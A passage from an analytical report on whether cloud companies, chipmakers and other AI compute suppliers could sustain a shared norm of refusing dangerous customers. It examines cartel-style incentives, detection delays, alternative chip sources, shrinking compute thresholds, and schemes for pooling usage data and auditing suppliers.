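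Ivaldi and colleagues find a similar pattern for a two-firm price cartel, where the smaller firm needs a δ of at least one minus its market share. They add that unequal shares often result from differences in cost or quality, which themselves make coordination harder.

A supplier that bears none of the harm is an even bigger problem. A neocloud with heavy debts and few assets, for example, may go bankrupt before it pays for much of the harm from a disaster. Such a supplier earns nothing from the risky customer while the norm holds, but earns its share of R if the norm collapses. It therefore prefers the collapse, so the other suppliers cannot deter it by threatening to abandon the norm.

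The prospect of new suppliers also weakens the threat. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that a firm has less to lose by cheating if it expects competitors to enter the market, because it expects the cartel's profits to disappear either way. Similarly, a cloud company has little reason to keep refusing customers if it expects new neoclouds to serve them next year.

### Would the others really retaliate?

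A threat works only if those who make it would carry it out, and Ivaldi and colleagues list this as a separate condition from the size of the punishment. Under a safety norm, the threat is that if Amazon serves a dangerous customer, Google and Microsoft will start to serve dangerous customers too. In the refusal model they would do so, because the harm happens anyway and serving those customers earns revenue. But executives who joined the norm because they care about safety may hesitate, and a supplier that expects this has less to fear from breaking the norm.

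Retaliation can also hurt the defector without adding to the danger. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European court case, Compagnie Maritime Belge, in which shipping companies had allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival. If Amazon defected, Google and Microsoft could similarly offer low prices to its best ordinary customers. They would lose money in the short run, so the threat would work only if Amazon believed they cared enough about the norm to accept the loss. A campaign against one rival would also risk legal trouble.

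### How long a defection stays hidden

So far we have assumed that the other suppliers react one period after a defection. If they take k periods to react, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P). With three suppliers and T = 1.5R, a delay of four periods raises the required δ from 0.75 to about 0.93.

At an interest rate of 10% a year, the threat would still deter defection if three suppliers took up to about three years to discover it. Ten suppliers would have about seven months. But suppliers may not expect the agreement to last, since companies merge, fail or change strategy. If it has a 30% chance of ending each year for such reasons, three suppliers would have about eight months and ten would have less than seven weeks.

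Customers and suppliers both have reasons to hide a defection. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argues that enforcing a cartel consists mainly of detecting secret price cuts, because a price cut loses its attraction once rivals match it. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one price cut, a seller who cuts prices for ten customers has a less than 10% chance of being discovered. The chance rises to 63% with 100 customers, and discovery is almost certain with 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartels to hold better against small buyers than against large ones.

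The buyers of AI compute are few and large. Stigler calculated that the fewer buyers there are, the more business a secret price-cutter can win before its rivals grow suspicious. With three sellers and regular buyers who return 95% of the time, it could win 11.3% of average sales from each rival if there are 20 buyers, but only 2.1% if there are 400. More sellers also increase the gain, since a cheater can take business from every rival. With 20 buyers, a cheater could win about 23% of its normal sales in total if there are three sellers. If there are ten, it could win 11.8% from each of nine rivals, or slightly more than its normal sales in total.

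Breaches of a safety norm are sometimes easier to detect than price cuts. If Amazon refuses a customer and that customer releases a large model six months later, Amazon knows that somebody served it, though perhaps not who. But if Google skips the safety check for one of its existing customers, no customer moves, so Amazon sees no sign of the breach. Amazon also cannot rely on what customers tell it. Stigler observes that buyers often invent offers from other sellers to get a better price, and a customer facing refusal could likewise falsely claim that Google had already agreed to serve it.

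Suppliers can also suspect a defection that never happened. Let d be the chance per period that a real defection triggers a collapse, and f the chance that a false alarm does. The agreement then holds if

D − C ≤ δ(d − f)(C − P) / (1 − δ(1 − f))

With three suppliers and T at 1.5R, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required δ from 0.75 to 0.79 if every real defection is detected. If only half are detected, the required δ rises to 0.91. If half are detected and the false-alarm rate is 20%, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the agreement. Suppliers can limit the damage from false alarms by suspending the norm for a while instead of abandoning it, as some cartels do with temporary price wars, but a short suspension also deters defection less. A rule that is easy to check can reduce the number of false alarms. For example, a threshold in chip-hours leaves less room for misunderstanding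 than a duty to refuse customers whose money is "of unclear origin".

### When retaliation comes too late

If a cartel member cheats for three months, the others lose three months of profits, but a breach of a safety norm may do damage before anyone reacts, and retaliation cannot undo it. The training run discussed earlier, which needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, would take about 22 days on 128,000 if the work divided perfectly among the chips. Suppliers that compared records every quarter might not discover the run until the customer had trained the model and left.

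*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development. The country that is behind could secretly resume work and catch up in 12 months. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so this time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A country with less time to respond needs more monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country after about 19 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the pause could last nearly 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the countries would not agree to a pause.

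Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts for countries, let alone for cloud companies. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breach 3.2 and a detected one 1.0. A 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. If a single breach could be catastrophic, suppliers need better monitoring than it takes to remove that incentive.

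### Who would join

The calculations above assume that every supplier has signed. In practice, some can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Economists therefore also ask whether an agreement is stable in the sense that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Gan borrows a version of this idea from Scott Barrett, an economist who argued that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries a reason to join and comply.

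A variant of the refusal model illustrates this test. Ten suppliers each have one risky customer, who cannot switch to another supplier. A supplier that refuses its risky customer loses R and saves the ten suppliers 1.5R in total, or 0.15R each. If six suppliers agree to refuse, each gives up R and gets back only 0.9R, so the agreement leaves them worse off. With seven members, each gets back 1.05R. None of the seven wants to leave, because the remaining six would then stop refusing. An eighth supplier does not want to join, because it would give up R to gain only another 0.15R.

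The stable agreement therefore has seven members. Each member gains 0.05R, while each of the three outsiders gains 1.05R, so every supplier would prefer to be an outsider, and they may argue for a long time about who signs. More serious harm makes the stable agreement smaller. If each risky customer costs the ten suppliers 4R in total, three members are enough to make the agreement worthwhile, and a fourth would give up R to save itself only 0.4R. The agreement then stops at three members, although all ten suppliers would be much better off if everyone refused risky customers.

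An agreement among seven suppliers may prevent nothing if a refused customer can go to a supplier outside it. To work, it would have to include everyone with enough chips to serve that customer. The suppliers could agree that it takes effect only once all the large ones have signed. No supplier would then have to refuse customers while waiting for the others to join, but any one of the large suppliers could block the agreement by not signing.

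### Trust

Even suppliers that would all gain from a norm may hesitate to go first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examine this problem for AI developers. They argue that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than the companies would like, and identify five factors that make cooperation more likely.

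One is trust, by which they mean a company's confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that takes advantage of the others, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, a company should cooperate when

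p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a and b are its payoffs from cooperating when the other company does and does not, and c and d are its payoffs from defecting in the same two cases. (This d has nothing to do with the detection rate above.)

The refusal model shows how trust and patience work together. With two suppliers and T at 1.5R, trust makes no difference if they meet only once, because each supplier does better by serving the customer whatever the other does. If the other refuses the customer, a supplier gains 0.25R by serving and nothing by refusing. If the other serves the customer, a supplier loses 0.25R on average by competing and 0.75R by refusing.

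If the suppliers meet repeatedly and any defection ends the norm for good, a supplier with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 should begin by refusing if it sees more than a 20% chance that the other will do the same. With a δ of 0.6, that threshold rises to 80%. Less patient suppliers therefore need more trust in each other to start, even when the agreement could hold in principle.

Askell and colleagues also expect repeated interaction to help, because companies can build trust early and have reason to avoid retaliation. They acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, can fail to cooperate without meaning to, and may disagree about what they promised. A cloud company that spends too little on its checks may believe it is following the norm.

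An agreement may fail to form even when the condition on δ is met. If every supplier expects the others to serve all customers, each does best by doing the same. Ivaldi and colleagues note that economic theory can identify the possible outcomes in an industry but is of little use in predicting which one will occur. Public announcements may help even if nobody can enforce them, because they change what suppliers expect of one another.

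### What models of AI labs add

Economists have recently studied restraint among AI developers, who face a problem similar in some ways to that of suppliers. The results depend heavily on how much the developers stand to lose in a disaster and whether they can react to each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms restrain themselves, even though they care only about profit and nobody enforces restraint. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because that firm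 can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In the high-risk case, shown by the zeros in the table, each supplier's own share of the harm is enough to make it refuse. This case probably does not describe most supplier decisions. A cloud company that rents chips to a reckless customer risks lawsuits and new regulation, but it will usually still be in business the next year.

Gan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three AI labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. Faster research helps a lab sooner develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and makes the lab more likely to win a commercial prize. It also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' value.

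Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. The measure is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed all the labs together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, since that is what the month costs them in delayed profits. A lab that decides alone requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) the importance of arriving early and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25% is again the cost of delayed profits, 0.50% arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

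A voluntary pledge to go slowly therefore fails in this model. If all three labs slowed to the pace that is best for them as a group, each would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab slows down, the others reduce the share of compute they spend on this research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under a rule that binds all three, it would be 6%.

Several of these numbers are assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose a value for the importance of arriving early that would make racing labs spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model is therefore a possible explanation of why labs would race that hard, but it is not evidence that they do. If the probability of catastrophe is 25%, a lab acting alone requires a reduction of 1.7% instead of 8.3%, still about seven times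 what the common rule requires.

The number of labs also matters in the baseline case. Two labs use 11% of their compute for capability research, three use 50%, and four or five use 95%, the most the model allows. This rise depends on Gan's choice to divide a fixed total hazard among the labs, so that each lab counts a smaller share of its own hazard when there are more of them. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, the compute each lab uses for research does not have to rise with the number of labs, so the result seems to give only limited support to the idea that a smaller group finds restraint easier.

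The result carries over to suppliers only in part. Each lab in Gan's model chooses one constant level of research for the whole period, so the others cannot punish a lab that breaks its pledge. The agreements in this section depend on the threat of punishment, so a pledge has a better chance among suppliers who can react to one another. Suppliers also generally feel less pressure to race, because most of that pressure comes from the prize for winning. A cloud company that refuses a customer loses one contract but does not normally lose the lead in its industry. The prize matters more to Google, which is also one of the labs, and to Nvidia, which owns shares in its customers.

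## Can buyers get their compute elsewhere?

If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refuse a customer, it can try a smaller cloud, lease chips that somebody else already owns, design its own or turn to Huawei. How far this weakens an agreement depends on how many chips each alternative offers, how good they are and how long the move takes. It also depends on who makes the chips, because most of the alternatives still rely on TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers, which could set conditions of their own.

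### Smaller clouds and accelerators already installed

The world had AI compute equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the total. The five hyperscalers, the Chinese companies and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owned all but a little over 4 million. Neoclouds, other businesses and research institutes owned that remainder, which is about 130 times the 32,000 H100s needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days.

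CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, could handle such a run by itself. According to Epoch AI, it has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity and at least dozens of smaller competitors. If CoreWeave gets as much computing power from a megawatt as OpenAI does, it has the equivalent of nearly 800,000 H100s, and the run would use about 4% of them. SpaceX has also begun to rent out capacity, and its customers include Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

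Neoclouds can match the hyperscalers on quality because they mostly rent out the same Nvidia chips. A customer that switches providers can keep its software, so the move itself probably takes days or weeks. Finding available chips is harder. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. A customer that needs new chips must wait for delivery and then for installation, which Epoch AI says takes weeks or months more.

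The leading developers appear to use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world total in operation at 16 million, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing advertisements at Google and Meta, but its owners could switch it to training if a buyer paid them enough.

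A condition on new sales does not cover chips already sold. Accelerators last for several years, and many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, more than the entire stock of 20 million at the start of the year. If Nvidia kept its share of about two-thirds, a condition on every chip it sold from January would cover some 40% of the world's compute by December. The same condition at TSMC would cover about 60%. Neither would cover the older chips, and a refused customer needs only a small fraction of them.

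### Chips that developers design for themselves

Google shows that a company can build up a large supply of compute with chips it designs itself. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs had a combined capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). But Google began work on them more than a decade ago, and Meta and Microsoft still make far fewer of their own chips than Google or Amazon.

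In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, an accelerator it designed with Broadcom. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months and, based on early tests, claims it has much better performance per watt than the best existing chips. Jalapeño is for inference (running finished models), so it would not directly replace the chips OpenAI uses for training.

Nine months is also only part of the wait. OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, with the first due in the second half of 2026 and the last in 2029, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*. In the meantime, OpenAI intends to buy TPUs from Google, according to an unnamed source quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out*. Buyers have to wait for ready-made designs too. Alphabet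 expects to book most of the revenue from its existing TPU sales agreements in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*.

Anthropic has gone further, with five-year equipment leases from Broadcom worth $161 billion. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* puts Anthropic's share at about half of the 32 gigawatts Broadcom expects to sell by early 2028. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that custom chips will outsell GPUs in units as soon as 2028.

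All this makes customers less dependent on Nvidia and the hyperscalers. It does much less to reduce dependence on TSMC, because TSMC manufactures these chips too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* raises the possibility of a second foundry for OpenAI. But Samsung also needs ASML's machines, and it is one of the three memory makers.

### Huawei and its foundry SMIC

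Huawei is the one large supplier that could eventually do without all of these companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power for the year, and at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

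The best of these chips, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, but distant chips communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones.

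Huawei still relies on foreign parts. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's chips for 2026 includes 430,000 older chips with mainly Samsung memory, which was stockpiled before US export controls took effect or smuggled in afterwards, and 80,000 newer ones with smuggled memory. The remaining 990,000 could use Chinese memory and processors made by SMIC. At half an H100 each, they come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Three-quarters of these chips use slower memory that suits only part of inference. Even this supply chain isn't fully separate, because SMIC makes its chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines, many of which came from ASML. However, ASML can't take back the machines it has sold.

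The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors a month. Other Chinese designers compete for the same supplies. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it also needs SMIC wafers and scarce high-bandwidth memory.

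In theory, 2% of Nvidia's output is more than enough for one large training run. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. At the H100's utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. But DeepSeek wants them for running its models rather than training them. When it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. Inc. Russia likewise describes Chinese developers as training on Nvidia chips and using domestic ones mainly for inference.

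A refused customer outside China would have trouble getting Ascend chips. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. A buyer that did get some chips would have to adapt its software, which could take months, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that training might still fail.

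### Which suppliers are hardest to avoid

The table compares the alternatives. The switching times are rough judgements from the evidence above.

| Alternative | Output or stock | Quality | Time to switch | Needs TSMC and the three memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds and other smaller owners | Just over 4 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (from Epoch AI's figures) | Mostly the same Nvidia chips | Weeks if chips are free, months if not | Yes, for new chips |
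| Accelerators already installed, all owners | About 20 million, end of 2025 (from Epoch AI's figures) | Mixed ages, still usable | As above | No, already delivered |
| Developers' own chips | Google almost 4 million, end of 2025 (Epoch AI); OpenAI's first due in late 2026 | Google's train leading models; OpenAI's are for inference | One to four years | Yes |
| Huawei | 880,000 made in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Half an H100 per chip; poor record in training | Many months, if chips are available | For about two-fifths of 2026 output |

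An agreement among cloud companies is the easiest to get around. Even if the four large ones all kept to it, a customer could use the same chips and software at CoreWeave or one of dozens of others. A condition set by Nvidia would close that route for new chips but push large buyers towards TPUs and their own designs. If TSMC set the condition, those buyers would have to move to Samsung or Intel, redesign the chip for another factory's process and wait for it to be made. ASML could reach all three foundries, but only slowly, because it would be bargaining over future machines while the existing ones kept printing chips.

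A drawback of setting conditions at TSMC or ASML is that neither deals directly with end users. TSMC would have to make Nvidia pass its condition on to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which would have to pass it on to their customers. The rule would then be hard to avoid in theory, but its effect would depend on how well the neoclouds check their customers.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A customer can also avoid the norm by needing less compute. Developers keep finding better training methods, so each year a model of a given ability takes fewer operations to train. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need this much after t years:

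compute needed = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year (g = 3), a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. It would need about 3,600 H100s for 90 days instead of 32,000, and at $2.35 an hour per chip the rent would fall from roughly $160 million to $18 million. A cloud company that still used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not start a check on this run.

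The factor of 3 is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If halving takes 14 months, the capability would still need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. If it takes 5 months, the capability would need only 3.6 × 10²⁴. The paper measured how well models predict text, on data up to 2023, so its estimate leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and other training done after a model has learned to predict text.

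Suppliers could lower the threshold by two-thirds each year to keep up. They would then have to check many more customers, since an order for 3,600 H100s is common for a neocloud, and the agreement would need many more members. A fixed threshold avoids this, but over time it misses more of the kinds of models that worried people when it was chosen.

The usual reply is that whoever has the most compute stays ahead, because they benefit from better methods too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Over the same two years, efficiency gains of 3 times a year would have cut the compute needed for an existing capability to a ninth. On this view, a threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs, because new dangers will appear there first, and customers without access to large clusters will only be able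 to train equally dangerous models later.

But a customer that was refused compute might not be delayed for long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Its 2024 analysis, which used a different method, estimated a lag of about a year. Neither figure measures how far behind a customer would be if suppliers refused it compute, since the developers of leading open-weight models had large clusters of their own. But after a similar lag, such a customer might be able to download a capability instead of training a model to get it. It would then need only enough chips to run the model, far too few to reach any training threshold.

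### Does restraint speed up rival suppliers?

Opponents of restrictions argue that a customer who cannot buy American chips will pay someone else to develop an alternative. US export controls on chips for China are the best available test of this claim, though they are much broader than any safety norm suppliers are likely to adopt.

Some evidence supports the argument. After Washington tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies' share of their home market to grow from less than 50% in 2025 to 86% by 2030, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Epoch AI also says the controls could improve Huawei's software by pushing Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, because Huawei learns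 from fixing the problems they run into.

Foreign suppliers have helped with the substitution. Huawei plans to stack processors on top of each other to make up for SMIC's older technology, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that join them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

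Buyers also stockpile before a restriction starts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls on it took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. If suppliers announced a safety norm months in advance, their customers could stockpile too.

Huawei has not come close to replacing the chips China lost to export controls. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has fallen over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast by 2027, and judges that export controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive. If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Nobody can observe how hard China would have tried to make its own chips without the controls, but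 it wanted them anyway, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which faced no such ban.

Export controls hold Huawei back mainly because they restrict its access to lithography machines and memory, as well as its customers' access to Nvidia chips. A norm among cloud companies would not affect Huawei's supplies. If the companies turned away Chinese customers in general, Huawei would gain business and its chips would be no harder to make, so the objection that restrictions help Huawei would be stronger against the norm than against the controls. But if they turned away only a handful of dangerous customers, Huawei would gain too little business to justify a new factory.

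## Could suppliers share safety information and check one another?

Google and Microsoft can't respond to a breach by Amazon if they never hear of it. If a customer orders a little from each of the three, none of them can tell whether its total exceeds a threshold. Suppliers would reduce both problems by telling each other more about incidents, particular customers and how much compute each customer uses.

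### Incidents, customers and totals

Suppose an intruder breaks into machines at CoreWeave through a flaw in the software that manages its chips. CoreWeave could send the software's maker and the other cloud companies traces of the attack (called threat indicators), such as the addresses it came from, the malicious files and the stolen accounts. The recipients could search their own logs for these traces and close the hole before anyone used it again. CoreWeave would have to admit the break-in, and if its report leaked before a fix was ready, other attackers would learn of the flaw. But CoreWeave wouldn't have to reveal prices or name customers.

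Warnings about customers are more delicate. If Amazon refused a company because its owner had supplied forged papers, it could warn Google and Microsoft, so that the company couldn't simply place the same order with them. But if Amazon were wrong, an innocent company might lose access to most of the market without knowing why. The risk is smaller if the warning contains a fact the recipient can check, such as a registration number that does not exist, and if the customer gets a copy. Each supplier should also decide for itself how to respond, partly because rivals who jointly refuse a customer may break competition law.

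Cloud companies could share totals by reporting how much compute each large customer used in the past month. This would reveal customers who split an order among suppliers to stay under a threshold. It would also show who buys how much from whom, which is what competitors would most like to know. The figures should therefore go to a third party, not to the other suppliers.

### A training run split three ways

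The 10²⁶ FLOP run needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If the customer splits it equally among three providers, each supplies about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and also below a warning threshold set at half that amount.

The customer can use the providers one after another or all at once. Moving from one to the next is easy. A trillion-parameter model, saved with everything needed to resume training, takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. The customer also has to copy its training data and set up its software three times. But, as noted earlier, 32,000 chips working together at one provider are easy to notice.

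Using all three at once is less conspicuous, since each provides only about 10,700 chips, but it is technically harder. The chips in a training run regularly have to combine their results. For the same model, one such exchange might involve 2 terabytes of data, which would take 160 seconds to send over that connection. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites synchronise after every step, the chips are idle about 94% of the time. If they synchronise every 500 steps, the chips are idle only about 3% of the time, though the model may improve less with each step. These figures are illustrative, and faster connections or compression would reduce the delay. Splitting a run therefore makes training somewhat less efficient and takes a good deal of engineering, but these obstacles probably wouldn't stop a skilled customer.

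If the providers pooled their figures every month, they would see 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the first month and 6.7 × 10²⁵ after the second. They would then know, with 30 days of training left, that the customer had passed the halfway warning. With quarterly reports, they would find out on the day the run finished.

### Adding up usage without showing it to rivals

A trusted third party, here called a clearing house, could do the adding up. One workable procedure would be this:

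1. The suppliers agree on how to identify a customer, for instance by country and company registration number, and on how to convert chip-hours into FLOP.
2. They share a secret key that the clearing house does not have. Each supplier uses the key to turn every customer's identifier into a code. The same customer gets the same code at Amazon and at Google. The key is necessary because company registers are public, and without it the clearing house could encode every registered company and look for matches.
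3. Every month, each supplier sends the clearing house the codes of its large customers and the compute they used.
4. The clearing house adds up the figures for each code over the past year.
5. If a total passes the threshold, the clearing house notifies the suppliers that serve this customer. It does not name the other suppliers or say how much each provided.
6. Each supplier looks up the code in its own records and carries out the customer check.

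Some information still leaks. Amazon learns from the notice that its customer also buys elsewhere. If Amazon provided a third of the threshold, it knows that others provided at least two-thirds. The clearing house may also guess who the largest customers are, since few companies use as much compute as OpenAI. And if any supplier gives the clearing house the key, it can decode the whole list.

Two independent organisations could run the clearing house so that neither sees what any supplier reported. Each supplier splits its figure into two random numbers that add up to it and sends one to each organisation. Suppose three suppliers provided a customer with 33, 33 and 34 units. The first might split its figure into 71 and −38, the second into −12 and 45, and the third into 20 and 14. One organisation adds 71, −12 and 20 to get 79, and the other adds −38, 45 and 14 to get 21. By combining their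 totals, they learn that the customer used 100 units, but not who provided them. Real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range, so that seeing one number doesn't help anyone guess the other.

Encryption doesn't help suppliers spot a customer that orders through three companies with three registration numbers. The suppliers could also submit codes for each company's owners, using the 25% ownership test from the customer check. But this would miss a company with five equal owners, because each holds only 20%. It would also raise false alarms about an investment fund with stakes in several unrelated start-ups, or a large business that runs finished models on three clouds and trains none.

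The clearing house can also only add up what its members report. If one of the three providers is a neocloud outside the arrangement, the pooled total for the run is only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What an auditor would need

Members could also cheat by leaving a customer out of their reports. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the American and European rules of the time lacked practical ways, such as random inspections, to catch violations. A private arrangement would need an auditor with access to records that the members don't normally show anyone.

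The auditor would first need a complete list of the supplier's chips, checked against the deliveries that Nvidia and other designers report. It would then compare the hours those chips could have run with the hours the supplier recorded for customers, its own teams and idle time. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours available in a year, so it could hide the run if 8% of them were unexplained. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, so 0.16% would be enough. Records that account for all but 1% of chip-hours would be convincing evidence against a hidden run at a small cloud company, but nearly worthless at Google, where the auditor would have to go through individual clusters.

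The auditor would also have to read customer files, and choose them itself. If a supplier did 5% of its checks badly, a random sample of 59 files would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad check. But if the supplier had skipped the check for a single favoured customer out of 1,000, a sample of that size would include that customer's file only about 6% of the time. The auditor should therefore read the file of every customer near the threshold. It could also pose as a customer with suspicious papers to see whether the sales team asks any questions.

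Finally, the auditor needs the right to tell the other members what it found. The members should pay it jointly, because an auditor paid by Google alone has a reason to be lenient with Google. Even then, the auditor could confirm that Google had followed the procedure, but not that Google had judged a customer correctly.

### Why companies keep quiet

Suppose each of six cloud companies discovers one security flaw a year. Reporting it costs the company $100,000 in staff time and lost reputation, and saves each of the other five $50,000. If all six report, each loses $100,000 from its own report and saves $250,000 from the others' reports. But each would do better by keeping its own discovery secret and reading everyone else's reports. The others could expel a company for hiding flaws, but they can't tell whether a company that never reports anything is hiding something or has nothing to report.

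Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, use game theory to study how competing firms decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share. In their model, sharing more gives a firm reason to invest more, and vice versa. Sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes, and larger firms benefit more from it. The finding about substitutes is fairly encouraging for cloud companies, since one rented H100 is much like another. But a company acting alone has no reason to consider how much its report helps everyone else, and a smaller provider such as a neocloud may gain too little to share at all.

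Fear also discourages sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief by an industry body for AI developers, warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that companies will hold back if telling each other about a problem means they must also report it to a regulator. This argument is plausible, though the Forum's members would benefit from lighter reporting duties.

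Warnings about customers create a different problem, because a supplier may gain by sending a false one. A cloud company that has lost a customer to Google could hint that the customer is dangerous. A supplier may also keep quiet about a dangerous customer that pays well.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Forum runs the closest existing arrangement. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and six of them have piloted it: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also the three largest cloud companies. The pilot does not include Nvidia, Oracle or any neocloud.

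The agreement covers flaws in AI models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards, and attempts to steal or tamper with models. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, but not compute totals. Members may use the information they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include profiling attackers but not deciding whom to rent chips to. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore take part mainly as AI developers rather than compute suppliers.

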